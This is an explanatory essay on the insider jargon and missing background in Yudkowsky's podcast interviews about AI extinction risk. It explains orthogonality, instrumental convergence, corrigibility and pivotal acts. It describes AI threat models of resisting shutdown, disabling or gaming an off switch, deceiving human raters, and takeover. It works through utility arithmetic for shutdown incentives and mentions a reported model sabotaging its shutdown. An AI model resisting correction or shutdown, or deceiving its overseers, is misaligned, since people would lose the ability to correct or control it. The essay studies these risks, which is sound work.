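# Insider Terms and Missing Background in Interviews About AI Extinction Risk

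## The interviews, the argument and the idea of inferential distance

Some writers and researchers argue publicly that advanced AI, built the way companies build it now, will probably cause human extinction. The best known of these AI doom proponents is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who made his case on several general-audience podcasts in 2023. Many listeners, including sympathetic ones, came away confused. They usually complained that he used insider terms, words with a special meaning inside one community, and relied on ideas that few people outside one internet forum had met before. Some people instead blame the number of new ideas and the short time available for them. Others think plain words would have been enough, or suspect that plain words would have exposed flaws in the argument.

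### Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong

Yudkowsky is self-taught and attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up AI development. He then came to fear that such AI would surpass people and endanger them, and the institute turned to that problem instead. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and for most of its history it did technical research on how to design an AI that would stay friendly to humans. In 2023, the year of the podcasts, it shifted its priorities to policy and public communication.

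LessWrong is the forum that Yudkowsky launched in February 2009. Its founding texts are the Sequences, several hundred of his essays on how to reason well, which say much about probability, cognitive biases and the philosophy of science. Much of the forum's vocabulary comes from them. Most of a cryptocurrency show's audience lacks the extensive background that a reader of the Sequences brings to an interview about AI.

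### Five interviews

Yudkowsky had spoken to outsiders before 2023. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular author, had him on the podcast *Waking Up* in 2018 and told him he had been a much requested guest, according to MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). By early 2023, ChatGPT had brought a talking AI to a mass public. Four long interviews followed within three months, and a fifth came after his book in 2025.

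- *Bankless*, 20 February 2023. Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman host this show about cryptocurrency, for listeners whom Hoffman calls "largely futurists" in the *Full Transcript* of the episode. They had prepared an agenda and abandoned it partway through. In the introduction, which they recorded afterwards, Adams admitted that the two of them "got caught flat-footed at times".
- *Lex Fridman Podcast*, 30 March 2023. Fridman, himself an AI researcher, holds long conversations with scientists, technologists and public figures for a large general audience.
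- *Dwarkesh Podcast*, 6 April 2023, 4 hours 3 minutes. Dwarkesh Patel's audience follows technology closely. His description of the episode, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), has him spending four hours on reasons why AI might not kill everyone while his guest explained why each was wrong. He sends hurried listeners to a stretch of a little over an hour, late in the recording, where the two debate his main grounds for doubt.
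- *EconTalk*, 8 May 2023, 1 hour 17 minutes, under the title *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023). Russ Roberts, of Shalem College in Jerusalem and Stanford's Hoover Institution, runs an economics podcast for curious lay listeners. He was not new to the subject, having recorded an EconTalk episode in March 2023 with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who also worries about AI.
- *The Ezra Klein Show*, 15 October 2025. Klein is a columnist at the New York Times with a broad, politically minded audience. The interview came a month after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The notes to The Ezra Klein Show ask, among other things, why Yudkowsky thinks he has not persuaded more people.

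Patel gave his guest more than three times as much time as Roberts did. This affects any comparison between the interviews, because explaining background takes time.

### The argument in six sentences

Yudkowsky had less time to organize his argument in these conversations than he would have had in writing. The clearest written version is MIRI's *The Problem*, which the institute put on its website in February 2025 and reposted on LessWrong that August as *The problem* (2025). It is a fair standard for judging what listeners had to piece together from the interviews, though MIRI had two more years to put the steps in order.

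Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at all of it, including science and military planning. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on up to trillions of adjustable numbers.

Gradient descent is the training method that sets those numbers. The mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown and indepth.dev's *How neural networks learn* explain that the numbers start out random, a formula scores how wrong the network's outputs are, and the computer repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that lowers the score. In symbols, each number *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error score, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the score rises as *w* rises, and *η* sets the step size.

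Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. MIRI divides the problem into outer alignment, which is picking the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do everything a human can do, and since progress has no reason to stop at the human level, superintelligence will probably follow soon after.
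2. A system that can carry out long and difficult projects will behave as if it has goals: it will keep steering toward some result and find ways around whatever blocks it.
3. Developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, and they have no reliable way to put the goals they want into a superintelligence or to check which goals it has.
4. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more control and nobody able to interfere, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would come into conflict with people.
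5. It would win, and people would die, either because they were in the way or as a side effect of what it built.
6. Developers cannot learn by trial and error here, because the first serious failure would kill them along with everyone else.

MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, and it asks for a worldwide ban. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively.

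Steps 1 to 5 form a chain, so a listener who rejects any one of them need not accept the conclusion. Step 6 is meant to answer the most natural reply, that engineers will fix this the way they fixed cars and aeroplanes, by watching what goes wrong. Anyone who is as confident in the conclusion as MIRI's leadership, based on this chain alone, must be even more confident in each step, so the support MIRI offers for each one matters.

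The main evidence for step 1 is the board game Go, where AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. Step 2 rests on the claim that a system can finish a long project only if it both adapts and persists, because plans keep getting disrupted. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes tactics freely and never stops trying to win. MIRI adds that a system can behave this way without human-like desires or emotions.

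The argument depends most on step 3, which is also where gradient descent comes in. The nudging procedure rewards good outputs but gives no one a way to specify what the system should care about. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that gradient descent matters because it shows how engineers can and cannot shape a modern AI. Their *Resources for Chapter 2* has the slogan "Grown, Not Crafted" and warns that such systems break assumptions people usually make about human inventions. To argue that training will produce the wrong goals, MIRI turns to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but humans ended up wanting other things that used to go along with that, such as sweet and fatty food. Once people could manufacture junk food, they could satisfy the taste without serving its original purpose. MIRI expects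 training to give AI similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which would hold up only until the system was powerful enough to satisfy them in some new way.

On step 4, MIRI says that the system needs no malice, and compares humanity to the crabgrass at a construction site. It considers the economic objection that even a far superior party gains by trading with a weaker one, and replies that this fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker. It gives the example of horses, which people did not keep trading with after cars arrived. On step 5, it asks the reader to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than normal, so that they do about two hundred years of thinking each week. It grants that experiments would still take time and that progress would not speed up ten-thousandfold. On step 6, it says that a system's good behavior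 while it has no chance of taking over is little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

Much of this support consists of analogies to a chess program, natural selection, horses and crabgrass. An analogy is a quick way to explain something only if the listener already thinks about what the analogy draws on in the right way. The evolution comparison works well for people used to thinking of natural selection as a process that optimizes for something, but less well for those who last studied it at school.

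### Inferential distance

Yudkowsky had described this kind of difficulty long before he had a podcast audience. LessWrong defines inferential distance as the number of steps or concepts that a person must share with a speaker before the speaker can get the point across. The distance depends on the claim and the two people involved, so the same claim can require more steps or concepts for one listener than for another.

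In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people habitually underestimate inferential distance, and he traces the habit to life in hunter-gatherer bands. A band had at most 200 members and no writing, so everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they should drink. News was almost always one step from what the listener already knew. In those conditions, a person who said something with no visible support really was a liar or a fool, and anyone who failed to see an obvious point was being stupid or stubborn. Yudkowsky suggests that people still judge speakers and listeners this way, even though some conclusions are now a hundred steps from common knowledge.

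His example is a biologist defending evolution. If the biologist tells a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation, the physicist will find this convincing, having grown up on a history of science, from Newton to Einstein, in which simple theories won. Someone without that history will find it only mildly interesting, since looking for the simplest explanation doesn't seem much help with office politics or a broken car. This listener decides that the biologist is arrogant and in love with a pet idea. The biologist, whose reason seemed decisive but didn't persuade, decides that non-scientists are idiots. Neither suspects that a step is missing. According to LessWrong, the biologist would have to explain what counts as evidence, and why some kinds are worth more than others, before mentioning any fossils, which is unlikely to work in a short conversation.

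A speaker should start from what the audience already knows or accepts and build the argument from there. Yudkowsky observes that explainers in trouble usually take one step back when they need to take two or more. He warns that if a speaker makes a claim they haven't yet supported, "the audience just thinks you're crazy." The same happens when a speaker visibly treats an argument as decisive before the audience has any reason to. Telling listeners that they lack the background doesn't help either, because it comes across as condescending.

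Step 4 of the extinction argument shows how quickly inferential distance adds up. Suppose a guest says that a superintelligence would stop people from switching it off. To follow this, a listener needs to understand that software can pursue a goal without feeling anything, and that no programmer typed the goal in. They also need to see that almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is running, so a machine could resist shutdown without any instinct for survival. The claim is almost obvious to a listener who has this background, but to anyone else it sounds like a film about a robot that is afraid to die, and they will reasonably object that machines are not afraid of anything.

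The hunter-gatherer story is a conjecture. Yudkowsky offers no anthropology or experiment for it, and a band with even one skilled healer or toolmaker would cast doubt on the premise that everybody knew everything. LessWrong also presents it as an explanation that some people have attempted. But the biologist's trouble is recognizable whatever its origin, and the advice to start from what the audience already knows is sound whether or not the story is true.

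Yudkowsky wrote his community's standard essay on losing an audience, and after 2023 he became the main target of the complaint that AI doom proponents lose theirs. LessWrong writers have kept linking to the essay, including in an April 2023 post titled "No, *You* Need to Write Clearer" and a 2025 post on lessons from briefing more than 70 lawmakers about AI. Writing the essay did not guarantee that he could avoid the problem himself. By his own account, speakers find it hard to notice that they have explained too little, because they feel patient and clear after going back one step. Even a speaker who knows exactly how much background his listeners lack may be unable to supply it in 77 minutes.

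Psychologists call a closely related failing the curse of knowledge. *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public* (Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an inability to remember that one once lacked a piece of knowledge, and connects it to scientists' trouble avoiding jargon. This failing in the speaker helps explain why speakers misjudge inferential distance, which is the gap between them and their listeners.

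A study by Rakedzon and colleagues suggests that jargon is hard to avoid, at least in writing. They built a program that sorts words by how often they appeared on BBC websites from 2012 to 2015, in a collection of over 90 million words. It classes a word as jargon if it appeared fewer than 50 times. They ran the program on 5,000 pairs of texts from two biology journals, each pair a technical abstract and a lay summary of the same article. The journals had told authors to avoid complex terminology in the summaries wherever possible. The summaries contained less jargon than the abstracts, but still more than the level recommended for the public. An earlier study that Rakedzon and colleagues cite found that readers need to know about 98% of the words in a text to understand it accurately.

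This fits the curse of knowledge but doesn't test it directly, since the program measured vocabulary and not what the writers remembered of their own ignorance. A word count is also of limited use for the AI interviews because it detects rare words such as "dendritic" but not familiar words used in a special sense, such as Yudkowsky's "alignment", or unstated premises.

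## What orthogonality, corrigibility and pivotal act mean, and what each takes for granted

A listener needs more background to understand "pivotal act" than "orthogonality" or "corrigibility", but a program that counts rare words would flag only the other two, because "pivotal" and "act" are both common. Orthogonality and a companion idea, instrumental convergence, help explain why a superintelligence could have goals that are bad for people and why it would then act against people. Corrigibility and pivotal acts come from attempts to prevent this.

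In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He starts by assuming that readers know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true. He tells anyone who doesn't, which would include most podcast listeners, to find a different introduction.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where a possible agent could sit at nearly any point. His examples include a superintelligence that only wants to count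 the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

The "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis makes sense only if "intelligence" has a narrow meaning. Bostrom uses it for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In everyday speech, people often expect an intelligent person to be sensible too, so to someone who hears the word that way, a brilliant machine devoted to sand grains will seem close to a contradiction. Yudkowsky makes a related complaint in *AGI Ruin*, that "smart" and "intelligent" work largely as words for status. So "intelligence" is hidden jargon here, and it may cause more trouble than "orthogonality", which listeners at least realize they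 don't know.

Listeners also have to distinguish understanding a value from caring about it. A con artist may understand honesty perfectly well and still lie. Bostrom finds support in David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't make anyone act without some desire, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, and Bostrom asks readers to grant only that such a man could still plan brilliantly.

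This defence depends partly on how Bostrom defines intelligence. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes good judgment about what to want could accept everything he says and still feel that he is talking about something else. Bostrom answers that his narrow definition is the useful one for predicting what a machine will do, since a system that fails a philosopher's test of rationality may still be very powerful.

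The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain the same premise with a story, *Orthogonality*. Birdlike aliens evolved to feel that a nest is correct when it holds a prime number of stones. One of them explains that an alien who pursues something else isn't disagreeing with them about whether thirteen stones is correct. The story avoids technical terms but is much longer than a definition.

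### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis claims only that a superintelligence with bad or random goals is possible, though people often hear it as a prediction that a superintelligence will have such goals. Similarly, an engineer could design a bridge that collapses under one pedestrian, but that possibility doesn't tell us how many such bridges there are. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site for alignment ideas, states that possible AI designs include both paperclip makers and nice AIs, and that the thesis has no bearing on which kind a researcher would want to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, but he also begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially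 arbitrary goals can exist.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, accuses AI-risk advocates of treating what is possible as if it were likely. The claim that is easy to defend is that high intelligence could go with almost any motivation, so AI need not be friendly. But advocates sometimes use this claim as if it showed that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other, and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely. Between the two is the plausible but unproven claim that the danger is serious enough to call for caution. The essay partly blames misleading language in the founding papers for the confusion.

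For example, a commenter on the LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* writes that an AI can have any goal, that its goal will be random by default, and that most random goals destroy humanity, then refers readers to Bostrom's paper for a description of this view. Bostrom does argue that an AI could have almost any goal and that many goals would bring it into conflict with people, but neither of his theses implies that an AI's goal will be random by default. He comes closest when he remarks that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

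Yudkowsky argues for "likely" separately, with an argument about training that is step 3 of the extinction argument. He gives further reasons for that step in *AGI Ruin*. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that learned exactly what earns their approval would learn the mistakes too. Such a system could also get high ratings by deceiving the raters or taking control of whatever produces the ratings.

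He also thinks training corrects beliefs much better than it corrects goals. If a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, and gradient descent can correct the belief. A system with the wrong goal may get every training example right and go wrong only in situations that training never covered. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does.

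Someone can reject all of this and still accept the orthogonality thesis. They might expect that training on human writing and human feedback will usually produce decent goals. A guest who just explains orthogonality again has not answered their objection.

A plain version of the orthogonality thesis is "a machine can be extremely clever and still want almost anything, good or bad". This is a good reply to the hope that a superintelligence would be too wise to hurt anyone. It loses the narrow sense of intelligence, since "clever" is only slightly better than "intelligent" at conveying it. "Can" is also ambiguous, because in ordinary English it means both "could exist" and "might well happen". A speaker who has only one more sentence should probably use it to explain that difference.

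### Instrumental convergence

If most goals were harmless, it wouldn't matter much that a machine could have nearly any of them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that even harmless-looking goals lead to harmful behavior. He expects sufficiently advanced AI of any design to protect itself, protect its goals from change and acquire resources, among other tendencies. He calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

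In a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he made the point with a chess-playing robot. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. That is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, so it will act to prevent being switched off.

Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent has a reason to protect its final goals because it would stop working toward them if someone replaced them. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking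 the count, since each check makes it slightly more certain of success. This assumes that the extra checks don't take away from anything else it cares about.

The thesis requires a system that has a goal reaching some way into the future, can recognize that people might switch it off, and can do something about it. An ordinary chess program lacks the last two abilities. Stockfish, MIRI's example of a program that never stops trying to win, only chooses among legal chess moves, and no chess move stops a person from closing the program.

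Some critics have taken the argument to be about programs like that. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, reads Omohundro as claiming that existing kinds of AI are goal-seeking systems for which the goal will justify any means. That reading has some basis, since Omohundro said in the 2008 talk that his argument applied to all the systems discussed at the conference, provided that they became sufficiently powerful. The whole argument depends on that proviso, which is easy to miss.

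The more common misreading is that the machine would fear death or crave power. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls audience members standing up red-faced to object, and others replying that he was treating machines as people or that the idea applied only to evolved or emotional systems. His word "drive" may have contributed to this, since, as Bostrom points out, it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with their other goals, and nobody would say they have a drive to file one. The chess talk also compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, which is vivid but puts human psychology back into the explanation.

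Both authors allow exceptions. Omohundro mentions a system whose goal is to turn itself off. Bostrom says that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to become smarter, and that an agent that can't easily get more resources may not find them worth the effort. He also considers rivals of similar power, who might already have taken the available resources, and says that nobody fully understands how such competition affects the argument. Even without these exceptions, a reason to resist shutdown may not be decisive, because an agent may have a stronger reason, perhaps one its designers gave it, not to resist.

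A speaker who moves straight from "instrumental convergence" to extinction has skipped the step of explaining why useful sub-goals would endanger people. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, attributes three theses to Bostrom's paper, though Bostrom states only two of them. The blog attributes the danger to some of the "good tricks" an AI would discover on the way to its goal, which are not benign. Gathering resources and staying switched on are harmless until the AI takes resources that people need or someone has a good reason to switch it off.

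Omohundro's short version is that a robot built to play chess should try to stay on, because being turned off means playing no chess. He says that his nine-year-old nephew understands this and can explain it to friends. A more general version would be "whatever a machine is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it has more to work with and nobody can switch it off". Both versions explain the reason without mentioning instincts. But they leave out what the machine has to understand and be able to do before the reason makes any difference, so they don't answer the objection about ordinary chess programs.

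### Corrigibility

The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" leaves room for engineers to counteract the tendency to resist shutdown. Corrigibility is the name for what they would have to achieve. In October 2014 MIRI announced a report on the subject in *New paper* (2014), and the authors presented it at a workshop the following January. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who include Yudkowsky, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They ask for at least four things:

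- The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them.
- It preserves their ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

Corrigibility takes instrumental convergence for granted, since without it there would be little reason to expect an AI to resist correction. It also assumes that developers will get the AI's goals wrong at first and need to change them. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with this assumption, explaining that even in the most optimistic case developers would have to improve an AI's goals step by step. It then discusses whether a smart AI would let them.

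Corrigibility requires more than an off switch, though a newcomer is likely to equate the two. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to program a simple system to stop when someone presses a button. Problems arise when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it or building a second system without one.

In their view, adding a rule against each of these doesn't solve the problem, because the system still has a reason to look for a method the rules don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build a system that has no reason to resist.

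### The off switch in numbers

A small example shows why this is hard. An agent has a task worth 100 points and a 90% chance of succeeding if nobody interrupts, so its expected score without interruption is 0.9 × 100 = 90. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, in which case it gets nothing. It can give up 1 point to disable the switch, and it picks whichever option has the higher expected score.

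- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.
- Disabling the switch is worth 90 − 1 = 89.

If the chance of shutdown is *p*, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 × (1 − *p*) points. That is less than the 89 points for disabling it whenever *p* exceeds 1/90, or about 1.1%. Above that threshold, the agent disables the switch, without any hatred or fear, because being switched off would lose it points and the designers didn't account for shutdown in the score.

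They could try to put it in by adding 90 points to the formula the agent maximizes whenever someone switches it off. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 90, which is more than 89. The agent would have no motive to touch the switch, however likely the shutdown.

The award must be neither too small nor too large. At 80 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 72 + 16 = 88, and the agent disables it again. At 100 points, leaving it alone is worth 92, but getting someone to press it is worth 99 if doing so loses the agent 1 point. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They warn that an agent with too large an award might do harm on purpose to frighten people into shutting it down. If disabling the switch and getting it pressed each lose the agent 1 point, any award between 85 and 91.25 works in this example, but the safe range narrows toward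 90 as that loss shrinks.

The right amount also changes as the agent works. Suppose a stroke of luck makes the agent certain to succeed, so uninterrupted work is now worth 100. With the award still at 90, leaving the switch alone is worth 98 and disabling it is worth 99. If the agent's chance of success instead drops to 0.5, leaving the switch alone is worth 58 and getting someone to press it is worth 89.

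So the award has to track the agent's prospects. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent to whether someone destroys it, imagining a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. Soares and colleagues use a version of that idea. Write *U*_N for the agent's normal score and *U*_S for a score that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets *U*_N. If somebody does, it gets *U*_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

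*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*_S | pressed; *a*]

Here E[…] is the agent's expected score in that case. The correction makes both cases equally good, so the agent will not give up any points to change the odds of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, since by then the correction is fixed and only *U*_S is left to maximize.

One remaining problem is that the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown system working in anything it builds. Suppose it writes a helper program, and making the helper obey the switch would lower the agent's score for normal work by 0.1 points. The agent will leave that feature out, because it scores 90 without it and 89.9 with it. *U*_S may heavily penalize a helper that keeps running after a shutdown, but the correction cancels the penalty in full. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in score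 and however bad the result.

The agent also gains by arranging to be switched off when things go badly. Suppose it can build a device that flips the switch whenever the task fails. The switch then stays untouched only when the task succeeds, so the average score with the switch untouched is 100, and the correction raises the shutdown score to 100 as well. Even after subtracting 1 point for building the device, the agent expects 99 instead of 90. In the paper's version, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It expects 5 points if it only watches the toss, and 10 if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. A more capable agent might cause damage after every setback so that people press the button.

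Finally, someone has to define what counts as shutting down. If the agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every machine at once could hurt people nearby, and taking the building down safely would mean leaving parts of the agent running for days.

Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about causes might fix the arranged shutdowns. They think the helper problem is harder, and they conclude that the solution may not involve maximizing a score at all. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic by 2022. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility. He compares making a system corrigible to teaching it all of arithmetic except that 222 + 222 should equal 555, and he expects any such exception to fail once the system meets problems unlike those in its training.

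In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even to their own disadvantage. He presents the theorems as a guide to where a solution might be found. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off and harm nobody. Such an AI might manipulate people into pressing the button, as Soares and colleagues feared, but Goldstein considers this less serious than they did.

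These results concern agents that choose consistently according to a score or a set of preferences. Nobody writes a score like *U*_N into a modern neural network, so the mathematics applies only to the extent that trained systems behave like such agents. Early tests have been hard to interpret. According to a commenter under the LessWrong post *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reported that a model had sabotaged its own shutdown and linked this to Omohundro's prediction. The commenter says the researcher Neel Nanda then investigated and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. A model that sabotages its shutdown because it is confused is still a safety problem, but it is not evidence for instrumental convergence.

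In plain words, an AI is corrigible if it lets people change it or switch it off and doesn't trick them or work around them. This covers the most important parts of the definition but leaves out repairing safety measures and passing the trait on to other systems. It also makes corrigibility sound like a product feature, so listeners will wonder why nobody has simply added it. A guest can explain why better with the numbers 72 and 89 than with any definition, if the host is willing to sit through some arithmetic.

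### Pivotal act

According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term "pivotal act" appeared on Arbital in 2015 and spread quickly after MIRI released a series of its 2021 conversations. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" originally also covered catastrophes, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good events that settle the outcome or greatly improve the odds.

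Arbital calls this a guarded term, meaning that people will want to stretch it and shouldn't. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would not count, because the danger from AI would be the same afterward. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Dealing 1% more slowly or raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not be pivotal, but raising it from 10% to 90% would be.

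None of this explains why anyone would need such an act. The missing piece is a race with a short time limit. MIRI's summary of the 2021 conversations has Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussing actions that would prevent any future AGI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years, and that one of them would have to use that time to stop everyone else. He sets out the reasoning more fully in *AGI Ruin*:

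1. The chips that AI runs on are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, five more groups will be able to.
2. If the leading groups agree to hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole world.
3. A group that builds a weak and safe AI hasn't solved the problem, because someone else will build a strong one.
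4. The first group with a strong AI therefore has to use it for something big enough to stop the others.
5. An AI capable of that is also capable of killing everyone, so the group has to align it first.

His usual example of a big enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI. He calls this a mild overestimate of the power required. He says that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of ideas that people will discuss in politics, so he uses an example he doesn't advocate and can say so to anyone who is outraged.

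A listener who has not accepted that there is a race and a deadline hears that a small group intends to build an overwhelmingly powerful machine and use it, without asking anyone, to destroy computers all over the world. To that listener the plan sounds like a coup, and explaining that the real plan would be different is unlikely to help. One LessWrong discussion is titled *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* (a fab is a chip factory). A reply there explains that people who talk about pivotal acts usually mean ways to end the period in which random people could suddenly kill everyone with AGI or biological weapons. Arbital's other examples are gentler and include making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today.

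Pivotal acts sound sinister to outsiders partly because of a misunderstanding, but some insiders who know the premises also object to them. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that humanity should make a large change of course for safety but objects to getting all of it from one act by one person, institution or AI. It argues that merely being an institution willing to carry out such an act has bad side effects, which might outweigh the benefits or prevent the act from happening. A commenter under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* makes a related point, that nuclear power plants are safe mostly because of many layers of protection and only rarely because of a heroic rescue. Another commenter replies that AGI is unlike anything before it, and that people can't tell from general rules about complex systems when they have met the exception.

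People can also reject the time limit. MIRI now asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, to bring about the complete halt that Yudkowsky named as the exception in step 2. If governments could enforce a ban for long enough, no private group would need to perform a pivotal act.

Even insiders misuse the term. The same LessWrong post reports that most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition, and that some use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter argues that people assume they understand the phrase because they already use the words "pivotal" and "act", whereas nobody had a use for the letters "CIA" before hearing of the Central Intelligence Agency. Another suggests a name like "gigayear benefit", which would sound like a technical term.

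A plain version of "pivotal act" has to begin with the race: "once one group can build an AI that could kill everyone, others soon will too, so the first group would have to use its AI to stop them". This omits Arbital's strict standard for what counts, as well as pivotal acts that don't involve stopping anyone, such as making people more intelligent. But it states the premise that the term leaves out, so listeners can dispute it.

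### The four terms compared

| Term | What a listener must first accept | Usual misreading | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | "Intelligence" here means skill at predicting and planning; understanding a value is different from caring about it | A superintelligence will probably have bad or random goals | A machine can be extremely clever and still want almost anything, good or bad |
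| Instrumental convergence | The system has a goal that reaches into the future, knows that people could stop it and can do something about that | The machine fears death or craves power | Whatever a machine is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it has more to work with and nobody can switch it off |
| Corrigibility | Most goals give a capable system a reason to resist correction; developers will get the goals wrong at first | The machine has an off switch | The AI lets people change it or switch it off and doesn't trick them or work around them |
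| Pivotal act | A misaligned AGI would kill everyone; several groups will soon be able to build one; agreements won't stop them in time; the first group can align its own AI | A private group plans to seize power or attack the world's computers | Once one group can build an AI that could kill everyone, others soon will too, so the first group would have to use its AI to stop them |

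## The view that insider vocabulary and missing background lost listeners

Many of the people who complained about the 2023 interviews wanted Yudkowsky to succeed. They already knew his argument, some of them believed it, and they were watching him explain it to large audiences who had never heard it.

### The complaints about Fridman and EconTalk

In a LessWrong discussion of the Fridman episode, which ran for 3 hours 23 minutes, one commenter liked the interview but thought it had skipped a foundational step for newcomers, the case for instrumental convergence. The commenter wrote that without it, listeners tend to assume a machine would come into conflict with people only after some further leap, which is harder to picture and seems easier to prevent. Another commenter agreed, and wrote that Yudkowsky's delivery suffered in many places because he assumed listeners had a lot of prior knowledge.

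Others blamed the host. One commenter complained that Fridman kept changing the subject as the conversation approached a crucial point, so Yudkowsky had to start building toward a new one. Two found it painful or frustrating to hear Yudkowsky repeatedly try to get Fridman to imagine being a fast-thinking mind in a box, in a world of much slower aliens. One of them remarked that people who aren't getting a point are often bored because they don't see why they should bother to get it. This is also a complaint about missing background, though not about vocabulary, since Fridman may have understood every word of the thought experiment without knowing its purpose.

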